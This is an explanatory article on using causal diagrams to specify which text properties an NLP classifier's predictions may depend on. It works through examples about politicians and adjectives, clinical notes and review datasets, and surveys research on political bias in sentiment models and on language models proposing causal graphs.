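# Causal diagrams as a way to specify what an NLP model should and should not depend on

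## Causal diagrams and what it means for a text model to depend on something

A causal diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly cause which others. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists use these diagrams to work out what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the rest of a system alone. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use them more narrowly, to specify which properties of a text a model's prediction should depend on and which it should ignore. They need to specify this because a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories, picks up any association that helps it predict the label, including some that its designers would reject.

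Causal diagrams come from the path diagrams that the biologist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines later developed most of the modern theory of causal diagrams.

### A classifier that reads political news

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) is a paper on measuring how much a given concept affects a text classifier. In this literature, a concept is a property of a text above the level of single words, such as its topic or tone. The paper's running example is a sentiment classifier that reads a news article and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how positive it is. The sample article is a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump that names several politicians and uses many adjectives, from "masterful" and "sunny" to "petty" and "vindictive".

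The classifier's score could depend on the adjectives or the names, and the two are often correlated because commentators use harsher words for politicians they dislike. An auditor who looks only at correlations may find that scores vary with the politician and conclude that the classifier is politically biased, when it responds only to the adjectives. The auditor can just as easily credit the adjectives when the classifier is responding to the names.

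In practice, a model's sentiment label can depend on whose name appears in a sentence. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from political news and asked seven large language models, in six languages, to classify the sentiment expressed towards the person named. A model that ignored the name would have given each sentence the same label every time, and none of the 42 combinations of model and language did this. The models tended to give politicians of the left and centre more favourable labels than politicians of the right and far right, and larger models showed the pattern more strongly than smaller ones from the same family. Differences in wording cannot explain the result, because the experimenters chose the names and kept the rest of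 each sentence fixed. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models may differ.

### Diagrams, equations and the do-operator

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the formal definitions in *Causal Inference*. A causal diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y and may affect it directly. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, since adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. Leaving out the arrow from X to Y is a stronger claim than including it, because it asserts that X has no direct effect on Y.

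For the political news classifier, a simple diagram has four variables: Politician, Adjectives, Text and Score. Suppose the choice of politician influences the adjectives, both influence the text, and the text determines the score. The arrows are then Politician → Adjectives, Politician → Text, Adjectives → Text and Text → Score.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its parents and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence that the diagram leaves out. Feder and colleagues write the text as X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε), where the C's are the concepts, g is the process of writing, and ε is the noise, which covers influences such as the writer's style and the length the editor asked for. Users of these models commonly assume that the noise terms are independent, but this assumption fails when two variables share a cause that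 the diagram omits.

The do-operator describes an intervention. Writing do(Adjectives = positive) means replacing the equation for Adjectives with the constant "positive" and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this removes the arrows into Adjectives. The procedure assumes autonomy, which means that forcing one variable to a value does not alter the mechanisms behind the others. This assumption is restrictive for texts, and Feder and colleagues state it explicitly as the assumption that one can change a single concept and leave all the others untouched.

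The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example of how much observing and intervening can differ. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get a migraine. Bananas have no effect on migraines. In the example, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If someone else decides whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way, because what she eats is then no longer evidence about her potassium level.

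### When a path transmits association

A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether it transmits association depends on the variables between its endpoints and which of them the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed by comparing only cases that share the same value.

| Pattern | Role of M | M left free | M held fixed |
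|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | Mediator: carries an effect of X on Y | Transmits | Does not transmit |
| X ← M → Y | Confounder: a common cause of X and Y | Transmits | Does not transmit |
| X → M ← Y | Collider: a common effect of X and Y | Does not transmit | Transmits |

The last row surprises most people. In a hypothetical newspaper, whether an article is about politician A or B is unrelated to how strong its language is. The editor puts on the front page only those articles that are about A or use strong language. Among front-page articles, every one about B therefore has strong language, while those about A vary. This association appears in the front-page articles but not in the newspaper as a whole. Front-page placement is the collider here, and conditioning on an effect of a collider can also create an association.

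A longer path transmits association only if no variable along it blocks the association. If every path between X and Y is blocked when the analyst holds certain variables fixed, the diagram implies that X and Y are independent given those variables. Researchers call this condition d-separation.

Mediators and confounders behave identically in the table. Wang and colleagues note that A → B → C and A ← B → C imply the same independence relations, so we cannot tell from observed independences which of the two is correct. The direction of the arrows has to come from knowledge of how the texts came about, or from an experiment.

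Usage of these terms also varies. Feder and colleagues apply "confounding" loosely to two correlated concepts, whether one affects the other or both have a common cause. The narrower sense in the table matters for what follows, because confounders and mediators need to be treated differently. "Mediator" can also refer to a component inside a network rather than a property of the text, as in the mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues (2020) that Feder and colleagues discuss.

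An analyst can estimate the effect of X on Y from observation alone by finding a set of variables that meets the back-door criterion. The set must contain no descendants of X and must block every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X. The analyst groups cases by their values on these variables, calculates the difference in Y between cases with and without X in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Every group must contain cases both with and without X. If every article about A were flattering, for example, there would be no unflattering articles about A to compare them with.

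### Two politicians and their adjectives

Suppose a collection of articles covers politicians A and B equally often. Positive adjectives occur in 80% of the articles about A and 20% of those about B. The classifier's score starts at 0.3, rises by 0.1 if the article has positive adjectives, and rises by 0.4 if it is about A. There are four kinds of article, depending on which politician the article is about and whether it has positive adjectives.

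| Politician | Positive adjectives | Share of all articles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 0.8 |
| A | No | 10% | 0.7 |
| B | Yes | 10% | 0.4 |
| B | No | 40% | 0.3 |

An auditor might estimate how much the positive adjectives matter by comparing the average scores of articles with and without them. Four fifths of the articles with positive adjectives concern A, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. One fifth of the articles without them concern A, so their average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, which is 0.34 lower.

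The formula for the score shows that adding positive adjectives to an article raises its score by 0.10. The diagram has a back-door path, Adjectives ← Politician → Text → Score, and holding Politician fixed blocks it. The difference in score between articles with and without positive adjectives is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10 for politician A and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10 for politician B, so the average over the two politicians is also 0.10.

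The other 0.24 comes from the politician. The share of articles about A is 0.2 among those without positive adjectives and 0.8 among those with them. Each article about A carries an extra 0.4, so the difference in shares adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Wang and colleagues explain the general point in terms of weights. The causal formula averages over the same mix of politicians on both sides of the comparison, while the observed difference uses the mix found with each value of the adjectives.

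The same figures also show the role of a mediator, here the adjectives. Articles about A score 0.78 on average and articles about B score 0.32. Nothing in the diagram causes Politician, so the gap of 0.46 is the total effect of the politician on the score. Of this, 0.40 is direct, meaning it does not pass through the adjectives, and 0.06 arises because writers use more positive adjectives for A (0.1 × 0.6). Replacing the name in a fixed sentence, as Elbouanani and colleagues did, leaves the adjectives unchanged and so corresponds to the 0.40. For real articles, this correspondence is only approximate. Feder and colleagues observe that a classifier could probably still identify a politician from the rest of the text after the name is deleted, so the concept is wider than the name.

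Suppose instead that a press agency writes the praise first and then decides which politician to attach it to. This reverses one arrow, giving Adjectives → Politician, and makes Politician a mediator. Every number in the table can stay the same, but the total effect of the adjectives on the score is now the full 0.34, more than triple the effect under the original diagram, because changing the adjectives changes who the article is about.

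A different classifier illustrates the false alarm over political bias. Suppose its score is 0.3 plus 0.5 for positive adjectives, with nothing added for either politician. Articles about A average 0.70 and articles about B average 0.40, but replacing the name in an article would not change its score.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

The do-operator describes what happens across a whole population of texts. A counterfactual concerns one particular text. An editor with a flattering article about A might ask what the article would have been like had it been about B, and the answer should make use of what the existing article reveals about its writer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by a procedure with three steps:

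1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from what was actually observed.
2. Action: set the chosen variable to its new value, as the do-operator does.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows from that variable, using the inferred noise.

The first step keeps the details of the individual case. *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a house that sold for more than expected because one buyer was in a hurry. An estimate of what the house would have sold for with a different garage should still assume that the buyer was in a hurry.

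Suppose the noise term for Adjectives in the flattering article is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 that measures how sparing the writer is with praise. The writer uses positive adjectives about A if the number is below 0.8 and about B if it is below 0.2, which reproduces the percentages above. The article is about A and has positive adjectives, so the number must be below 0.8. A quarter of the values below 0.8 are also below 0.2, so if Politician were set to B, the article would have positive adjectives with probability 0.25. Its expected score would then be 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.325, compared with its actual score of 0.8.

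If a step is left out, the procedure answers a simpler question. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), without the action step it answers questions about association, and without the abduction step it answers questions about intervention. For example, an editor who assigned an article on B knowing nothing about the writer would expect positive adjectives with probability 0.20.

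The figure of 0.25 depends on how the noise enters the equation. Suppose instead that two unrelated chance events decide whether the writer would praise A and whether the writer would praise B. The existing article then gives no information about whether the writer would praise B, and the counterfactual probability falls to 0.20. If the writers who would praise B are exactly those who would not praise A, the probability is zero. All three versions imply the same observations and the same results from interventions, so no observational or experimental data could distinguish them. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual quantities in general often cannot be recovered even from randomised trials. For a text classifier, the only difficulty is determining what the alternative article would contain. Once somebody has written that article, running the classifier on it gives the score.

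The three steps also follow the standard reading of "had it been otherwise", which holds the background conditions fixed and overrides one causal law. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explores the alternative, in which the laws stay the same and different background conditions account for the change. Work on text models generally uses the standard reading.

### The true label and the model's output

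In all of these calculations, the outcome was the model's score. The true label is a separate variable, which for sentiment is what a careful reader would judge the article to express. Feder and colleagues note that people typically build causal models to understand real-world outcomes, whereas anyone explaining a classifier treats its decision as the outcome.

A diagram that includes the true label describes why writers choose their words and how readers judge them, while one that includes the score describes the model's behaviour. A trained classifier computes its score from the text alone, so the true label of a new article has no arrow into the score. The classifier uses labels only during training, when labelled articles shape what it computes. If flattering articles in the training data are mostly about A, the classifier can reduce its errors by giving weight to A's name, even if the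 name has no effect on how readers judge an article.

The two diagrams also need different kinds of evidence. An engineer can find out what changes the classifier's score by running it on edited texts. To find out whether readers would have judged those texts differently, she needs knowledge of the readers or new labels from them, however many times she runs the classifier.

A specification constrains a model's behaviour on the basis of facts about the world. Elbouanani and colleagues give the example "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and hold that a reliable classifier should return the same sentiment whatever name replaces X, because the sentence is equally favourable to anyone named in it. To keep this justification sound, they dropped sentences in which a new name would produce a falsehood or bad grammar, such as those containing "US President Donald Trump".

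Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They define counterfactual invariance as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when one variable changes and everything that variable does not affect stays fixed. This is a condition on the predicted label, but the intuitions behind it concern the true label, and those intuitions can mislead. In one example, a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" alters the prediction. This may be reasonable even though it looks like a fault, because an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which other customers do find more helpful.

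The direct effect of 0.40 in the worked example likewise describes the classifier. Whether it is a defect depends on what the label records, which can't be determined from the formula for the score. If the label records the sentiment of the writing, and readers judge that by the words regardless of the subject, the effect should be zero. If the label records whether A's supporters will share the article, the classifier can legitimately depend on the name, and removing the name's influence would make its predictions less accurate.

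## Drawing the diagram of a prediction problem and finding confounders and mediators

What a label records depends on who produced it and what they had in front of them at the time. Drawing the causal diagram of a prediction problem therefore begins with the history of the dataset. It takes five steps:

1. List the concepts that shape the text, such as its topic, its tone and the person it describes.
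2. Add the label, as a separate variable from the model's score.
3. Decide whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.
4. Add the rules that decided which texts entered the dataset.
5. Mark each pair of variables that may share an unrecorded cause, usually with a dashed line.

The list of concepts could go on indefinitely. Feder and colleagues admit that it is not clear which concepts count as generating a text, and they leave the choice to the modeller's view of the world. Veitch and colleagues avoid most of these choices by starting from a single concept that should not influence predictions. They divide the text into parts by whether that concept affects them and whether they affect the label, without specifying what each part contains. For the enthusiastic shoe reviewer, the diagram needs to show that enthusiasm changes some part of the review that readers find helpful,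 but not whether that part is length, detail or something else.

The rules for including examples in a dataset can create associations that do not exist outside it. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do, so horror is associated with high ratings in the dataset even if it is not among films in general. In the diagram, Genre and Rating both have arrows into a variable called Selected, and using the dataset means conditioning on that variable.

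An unrecorded cause is often a person. Feder and colleagues describe a doctor who writes wordy notes and also sees more severely depressed patients than other doctors do. A model trained on the hospital's notes could learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression. It would do well on this doctor's notes but put other doctors' patients at risk. If the dataset does not say who wrote each note, the diagram needs a dashed line between Writing style and Depression.

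### Which way the arrow between text and label points

Veitch and colleagues compare two tasks that use reviews, one of which is predicting helpfulness votes. Customers vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and the diagram contains Sentiment → Text → Votes. Product type may be a common cause of sentiment and votes, since book buyers might write more positive reviews and also be quicker to call a review helpful.

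In the other task, a model reads a film review and predicts its star rating. The reviewer's opinion shapes the review, so the arrow runs from label to text. The film's genre also shapes the text, which gives Rating → Text ← Genre. A dashed line between Rating and Genre represents the possibility that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to every film they see.

The arrow runs from label to text even if the reviewer chooses the star rating after writing the review, because the stars record an opinion the reviewer held before writing. A different opinion would have produced a different text, but changing the stars on the website afterwards would not.

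Researchers call prediction causal when the model's input causes the label and anti-causal when the label causes the input. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats whichever variable came first as typically the cause, provided that people produced the other in response to it. This rule does not apply if both arose from a third variable. The instructions to annotators usually show which came first. For example, if annotators were asked to translate English sentences into Spanish, the English is the cause and the Spanish is the effect.

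| Dataset | How people produced it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | Customers read a review and voted on it | Causal: text → votes |
| Star ratings | A viewer formed an opinion and wrote a review expressing it | Anti-causal: opinion → text |
| Sentiment labels from hired readers | Annotators read a finished text and judged it | Causal: text → judgement |
| SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages | Annotators received a piece of text and wrote a question that it answers | Anti-causal: answer → question |
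| Natural Questions, a set of real search queries | Someone typed a query and an annotator then supplied the answer | Causal: question → answer |

The name of a task therefore does not determine its causal direction. Jin and colleagues list review sentiment as anti-causal because they mean the author's own sentiment. If a company paid readers to judge the same reviews, the text would cause the label. The text also causes the label in the political news sentences discussed earlier, when the labels record how a careful reader would judge them. Jin and colleagues say intent classification can have either direction, since the label may come from the author before writing or from an annotator afterwards. They warn against applying their categories without checking how a particular dataset was produced.

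### Traces of direction in the data

Jin and colleagues also looked for signs of causal direction in the data. They relied on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect share no information. For example, the person who asks a question and the person who answers it may never have met.

The principle implies that semi-supervised learning, in which engineers add unlabelled texts to a small labelled set, should not help when the text is the cause, because the extra texts carry no information about how people label them. It may help when the text is the effect, because the distribution of texts then depends partly on the labels. Domain adaptation, in which engineers adjust a model to a new kind of text using a few labelled examples, should instead work better when the text is the cause, because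 a change in the texts then leaves the labelling process intact.

To test the prediction about unlabelled data, they encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They then made two datasets, adding random noise to the English in one and to the encrypted version in the other, so that the noisy version was the effect. Semi-supervised training raised scores on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with the correct output, by 1.84 and 4.05 points when the model predicted the effect, and by 38 points in both datasets when it predicted the cause. Some of this difference may come from the design, because a model that predicts the effect has to reproduce random noise, which it cannot learn to do.

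Jin and colleagues found smaller differences in published work. The average improvement from semi-supervised learning was 0.04 points across 55 results on causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 results on anti-causal tasks. For domain adaptation, it was 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points on 11 anti-causal tasks. Both differences were statistically significant, but results on causal tasks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points for semi-supervised learning. Causal tasks such as tagging and summarisation also differ from sentiment classification in many ways besides direction. They acknowledge that selection bias and uneven research effort across tasks may have exaggerated the gaps.

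They also used language models to compress six sets of translations whose original language they knew. They compressed each set in two orders, first the originals and then the translations given the originals, and the reverse. Starting with the originals gave the shorter total in every set except French originals with English translations. For English originals with Spanish translations, the total was about 2,080 kilobits starting with the originals and 2,427 starting with the translations.

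These signs could help someone whose dataset has no documentation, but they are much weaker evidence than the annotators' instructions. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats Jin and colleagues' recommendation that anyone collecting new data should record its causal direction, and should do so for each pair if the dataset mixes both directions. The record is also useful in training, because the causal direction determines which statistical penalty can make a model ignore a concept.

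### Reading the role of each variable

The treated concept is the one whose influence an analyst wants to measure or remove. To find mediators, she follows the arrows forward from the treated concept to the outcome. Every variable between the two on such a route is a mediator. To find confounders, she follows the arrows backwards from the treated concept. A variable she reaches this way is a confounder if the arrows also lead from it to the outcome by a route that avoids the treated concept. Otherwise, she can ignore it. A variable where two arrowheads meet on a path is a collider on that path.

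These roles depend on which concept is treated. In the news example, Politician is a confounder for the effect of the adjectives, and Adjectives is a mediator for the effect of the politician. A list of "variables to control for" is therefore useful for only one treated concept.

If a confounder is left out, the estimated effect of the treated concept includes the confounder's influence. In the news example, this raised the apparent effect of positive adjectives from 0.10 to 0.34. Holding a mediator fixed removes any part of the effect that passes through it. The result is the direct effect, which is valid to estimate but is the wrong quantity if the goal is the total effect.

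Conditioning on a collider creates a misleading association, as in the front-page example. Any collection of hospital notes has this problem before anyone trains a model on it. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital, so patients who have one are less likely to have the other.

Holding fixed everything that precedes the treated concept, and nothing that follows it, excludes mediators but can still include bad controls, because some colliders also precede the concept. Suppose the treated concept is depression, and a patient's income affects both her risk of depression and the ward she is on. Her age also affects her ward, and it affects how much of her note is about falls, which a classifier uses. Comparing only patients on the same ward makes income correlate with age, and so makes depression correlate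 with the text about falls. Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, compared the size of this bias with that of ordinary confounding. In linear models, M-bias tended to be relatively small. When they departed slightly from the pure M shape, confounding bias grew faster than M-bias, and they concluded that adjusting for such a variable is generally better. In the ward example, an analyst who is unsure whether the ward is a confounder should usually adjust for it. This advice covers only variables that come before the treated concept, so it does not justify adjusting for a mediator or ignoring the selection of texts by label. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) derives the size and sign of the bias for colliders that come before or after the treatment, when all variables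 are binary.

### A doctor's recommendation as a mediator

Feder and colleagues use clinical notes to show how one concept can cause another. A classifier uses a note to determine whether the hospital should keep or release the patient, who may have depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. In one of their diagrams, all three influence the doctor's recommendation, which generates the note.

They write that removing depression from this system would capture both its direct effect and its effect through the recommendation. As they describe the diagram, however, the recommendation alone generates the note, so there is no direct effect to capture. A direct effect needs an additional arrow from Depression to Note, which is realistic if the doctor describes the patient's symptoms as well as the treatment. With that arrow, and leaving the other conditions aside, depression affects the score along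 two routes:

- Depression → Note → Score
- Depression → Recommendation → Note → Score

Suppose the classifier's score for keeping a patient is 0.1, plus 0.2 if she is depressed, plus 0.5 if the doctor recommends treatment. The doctor recommends it for 90% of depressed patients and 30% of the others.

| Depressed | Treatment recommended | Share of patients with this depression status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
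| Yes | Yes | 90% | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 30% | 0.6 |
| No | No | 70% | 0.1 |

Depressed patients score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 on average, and other patients score 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. If nothing confounds depression and the score, the total effect of depression is 0.50. The direct effect is the difference among patients with the same recommendation, which is 0.20 (0.8 − 0.6, or 0.3 − 0.1). The remaining 0.30 arises because depression makes a recommendation 60 percentage points more likely and a recommendation adds 0.5 to the score.

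An analyst who controls for the recommendation out of caution would therefore report 0.20 and miss more than half of depression's effect on the score. To measure the effect of the recommendation instead, she would have to hold depression fixed, because depression would then be a confounder. Suppose half of all patients are depressed. Depressed patients then make up three quarters of those with a recommendation and one eighth of those without, so the raw difference in average score between the two groups is 0.625, although the recommendation itself adds only 0.5.

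These figures also show why Feder and colleagues consider it impossible to remove all information about depression from a text while preserving all information about the recommendation. Someone who knows only that the doctor recommended treatment can infer a 75% chance of depression, compared with 12.5% if the doctor did not. Removing the recommendation is even harder in their version of the diagram, because if nothing else generates the note, it would be blank without a recommendation.

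When several conditions influence the recommendation, measuring the direct effect carries a further risk because the recommendation is a collider as well as a mediator. In another hypothetical clinic, half of the patients have depression, half have anxiety, and the two conditions are independent. The doctor recommends treatment to anyone with either condition. The classifier works as before but also adds 0.2 for anxiety.

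Among patients with a recommendation, those with depression score 0.9 on average, since half of them also have anxiety. Those without depression all have anxiety, since otherwise they would not have received a recommendation, and they score 0.8. The difference is 0.1, half the true direct effect of depression. Holding anxiety fixed as well corrects the error. Among anxious patients, those with depression score 1.0 and those without it score 0.8, a difference of 0.2.

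### When depression alone decides the recommendation

In the other diagram, depression is the only condition that influences the doctor's recommendation. Feder and colleagues conclude that nobody could then estimate the effect of either variable on the classifier, but this does not follow from the diagram alone. If doctors differ in how readily they recommend treatment, some depressed patients will not get a recommendation and some patients without depression will, so the comparisons in the table will still work.

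The two effects can't be separated when depression completely determines the recommendation. If every depressed patient receives one and nobody else does, the two middle rows of the table are empty. Notes with both depression and a recommendation score 0.8, and notes with neither score 0.1. A classifier that adds 0.2 for depression and 0.5 for the recommendation would produce this gap of 0.7, but so would one that adds 0.7 for either and nothing for the other. Collecting more notes of the same two kinds would not help.

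The total effect of depression is still 0.7 if there is no confounder. Feder and colleagues are more pessimistic because their method deletes a concept instead of switching it from "yes" to "no". The doctor's rule gives a recommendation for a patient who is depressed and for one who is not, but not for a patient whose note has lost all information about depression.

An engineer could still write an artificial note that describes severe depression but contains no recommendation, and run the classifier on it. The result would separate the two influences for that classifier. But the clinic never produces such notes, so the training data doesn't favor any particular way of dividing the 0.7 between the two influences. Another classifier trained on the same notes might divide it differently.

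### Testing a diagram

Each arrow left out of a diagram is an assumption that can be tested against data. If the recommendation alone generates the note, notes for depressed and other patients with the same recommendation should be alike on every measure, including the classifier's score. In the worked example their scores differ by 0.2, so the hospital's data would contradict a diagram with no direct arrow from depression to the note. A match with the data is weaker evidence for a diagram than a mismatch is against it, because a small sample can hide a difference and other diagrams may imply the same result.

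Some diagrams imply nothing worth testing. In the news example, an arrow connects every pair of variables among Politician, Adjectives and Text. The only missing arrows are those from Politician and Adjectives directly to Score, and they are missing because the classifier reads only the text. Therefore, no collection of articles could show that this diagram is wrong about how journalists write.

Other diagrams, such as a chain and a common cause, differ in meaning but make identical predictions. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) point out that an analyst without outside knowledge must add an assumption, such as one about the shape of the errors, to choose between X → Y and Y → X. The compression test of Jin and colleagues relies on such an assumption. Colliders are easier to detect because they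 imply different independences from a chain or a common cause.

No test of this kind can rule out hidden confounders. Sensitivity analysis instead estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an auditor finds a gap of 0.5 between the scores of depressed and other patients in a dataset that does not name the doctors. She suspects that one doctor's wordy style adds 0.3 to a note's score, and that this doctor writes 60% of the notes for depressed patients and 20% of the rest. If the influences add up, the doctor would account for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the gap, leaving 0.38 for depression.

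She can repeat the calculation for other values. The doctor's style would have to add at least 0.5 to explain the whole gap, and 0.5 would be enough only if this doctor saw every depressed patient and nobody else. A reader who finds that implausible can accept that depression has some effect without knowing who wrote each note.

### Diagrams proposed by language models

Data alone rarely determine a diagram, so people have asked large language models to supply the missing knowledge. Earlier models had trouble with basic operations on a diagram even when they were given one. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) posed 2,808 questions about graphs whose variables were labeled with letters, on tasks such as checking d-separation and finding back-door adjustment sets. GPT-4 answered 60.5% correctly, and the other five models about 40%.

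Extracting a diagram from a text that describes it is easier than proposing one from general knowledge. Researchers score both tasks with F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model found. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 scored above 85 out of 100 extracting diagrams from clean descriptions. Smaller models did much worse when the descriptions contained noise.

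Language models' high scores for proposing causal diagrams often reflect memory of published diagrams. Srivastava and colleagues tested models on Asia, an eight-variable teaching example about lung disease that many studies use as a benchmark. Given only its name and list of variables, models such as GPT-4 could reproduce every arrow. In the same test, the models produced no correct arrows for four graphs that specialists published after the models' training data ended. One method that relies on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a newer graph about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the model's proposals with statistical tests on data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. The five specialists behind the Alzheimer's graph also disagreed with one another, and the published version keeps only the arrows that at least two of them supported.

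Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, took six published graphs and asked 12 open-weight language models, for every ordered pair of variables, whether the first directly causes the second. The models proposed far too many arrows. They answered yes for 40.0% of the pairs in which one variable affects the other only through a mediator, 36.0% of the pairs in which the true arrow runs the other way, and 28.2% of the remaining pairs without an arrow.

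The models also gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in more than four fifths of their errors on mediated and reversed pairs. Offering both directions and "no direct edge" as options in a single question did not reliably help. Kumar and colleagues note that some of these errors may be defensible, because each published graph reflects one group's choices about what to include. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so stronger proprietary models may do better.

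Confusing mediated effects with direct ones is an especially serious error in an NLP specification. A designer who accepted a false arrow from Depression to Note would try to remove a direct influence that does not exist, and might ignore the recommendation, through which the whole effect passes.

Newer models seem to make this error less often, but the evidence comes from the benchmark that earlier models had memorised. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Asia. GPT-5.2 scored 1.00 and DeepSeek-R1 came close. Several weaker models drew an arrow straight from smoking to breathlessness and skipped the diseases in between, even when the descriptions stated the indirect route. Descriptions helped small models a lot. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.293 with only the variables' names and 0.842 with hints about the structure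 as well.

Recent methods treat a model's proposals as guesses to check against data. The method in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) samples proposals repeatedly and keeps the arrows that help explain the observations. On a standard benchmark and a network built by obstetric experts, its diagrams implied fewer wrong causal effects than diagrams a model wrote in one attempt or diagrams learned from data alone. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) combines the probabilities that models assign to arrows with statistical learning, and hides the variables' real names so that the models cannot recall a familiar graph. Kumar and colleagues found that agreement between differently worded prompts also helps filter proposals. For the larger models, keeping only arrows that at least four of five prompts supported raised the share of correct ones from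 25% to 33%.

Language models can also run experiments themselves, but they do not always choose informative ones. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked as an agent in simulated systems. In one set of 15 runs, it never ran a controlled experiment by changing one candidate cause while holding the others fixed. It identified the direct causes correctly in 14 cases when the researchers supplied the results of such experiments, compared with 9 when it had evidence that was true but misleading.

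## Deciding which influences a model may use

A correct diagram shows which influences exist, but someone still has to decide which of them a model may use. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, discuss a dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, because women applied more often to competitive departments. Among applicants to the same department, women did slightly better than men. The diagram therefore contains Gender → Department → Admission. Two critics who agree on this diagram may still disagree about whether the path is acceptable. One may accept it because applicants choose their own departments, while the other may object that schools steer girls towards particular subjects.

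The same path can also be acceptable in one setting and not in another. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of a physical fitness test on which men and women score differently. An employer could reasonably use the result to hire construction workers, but not to hire accountants. Veitch and colleagues likewise let the analyst decide whether a prediction about a film's reviews may depend on its genre.

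### Requiring a prediction to stay the same

The strictest specification is counterfactual invariance, which forbids every influence of a concept. Veitch and colleagues write Z for the concept and X(z) for the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is then invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, with exceptions only in cases of probability zero. For example, a sentiment model that is invariant to cuisine gives "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score.

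The condition applies to each text separately. Suppose changing the politician in a set of articles raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. The average effect is zero, but the model is not invariant.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts to show what an invariant model can use. The examples here concern the helpfulness of shoe reviews, where Z is the reviewer's enthusiasm.

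| Part of the text | Does Z affect it? | Does it affect the label? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part not caused by Z | No | Possibly | Whether the shoes run small |
| The part that does not cause the label | Possibly | No | Exclamation marks |
| The part tied to both | Yes | Yes | Length and detail |

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that Z does not cause. Ordinary training does not restrict a model to that part. For example, a model trained to predict helpfulness votes may use exclamation marks. They do not make a review more helpful, but they reveal enthusiasm, which may be correlated with the votes for another reason, such as the type of product.

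When the label causes the text, as with star ratings, the division depends on which parts of the text the label affects. An actor's name can belong to the part that depends on both the rating and the film's genre. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, so whether a review names him depends on both.

### What strict invariance discards

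Veitch and colleagues call the association between a concept and a label purely spurious if the label is independent of the text, given the concept and the part of the text that the concept does not cause. Suppose the habits of book buyers, described earlier, are the only reason that enthusiastic reviews collect more votes, and no reader cares about a review's length or tone. Then, among equally enthusiastic reviews with the same information about the product, nothing else in the text helps predict the votes.

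Invariance is a sensible goal in this case. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance across datasets that share the diagram and the frequency of each label but differ in confounding or selection.

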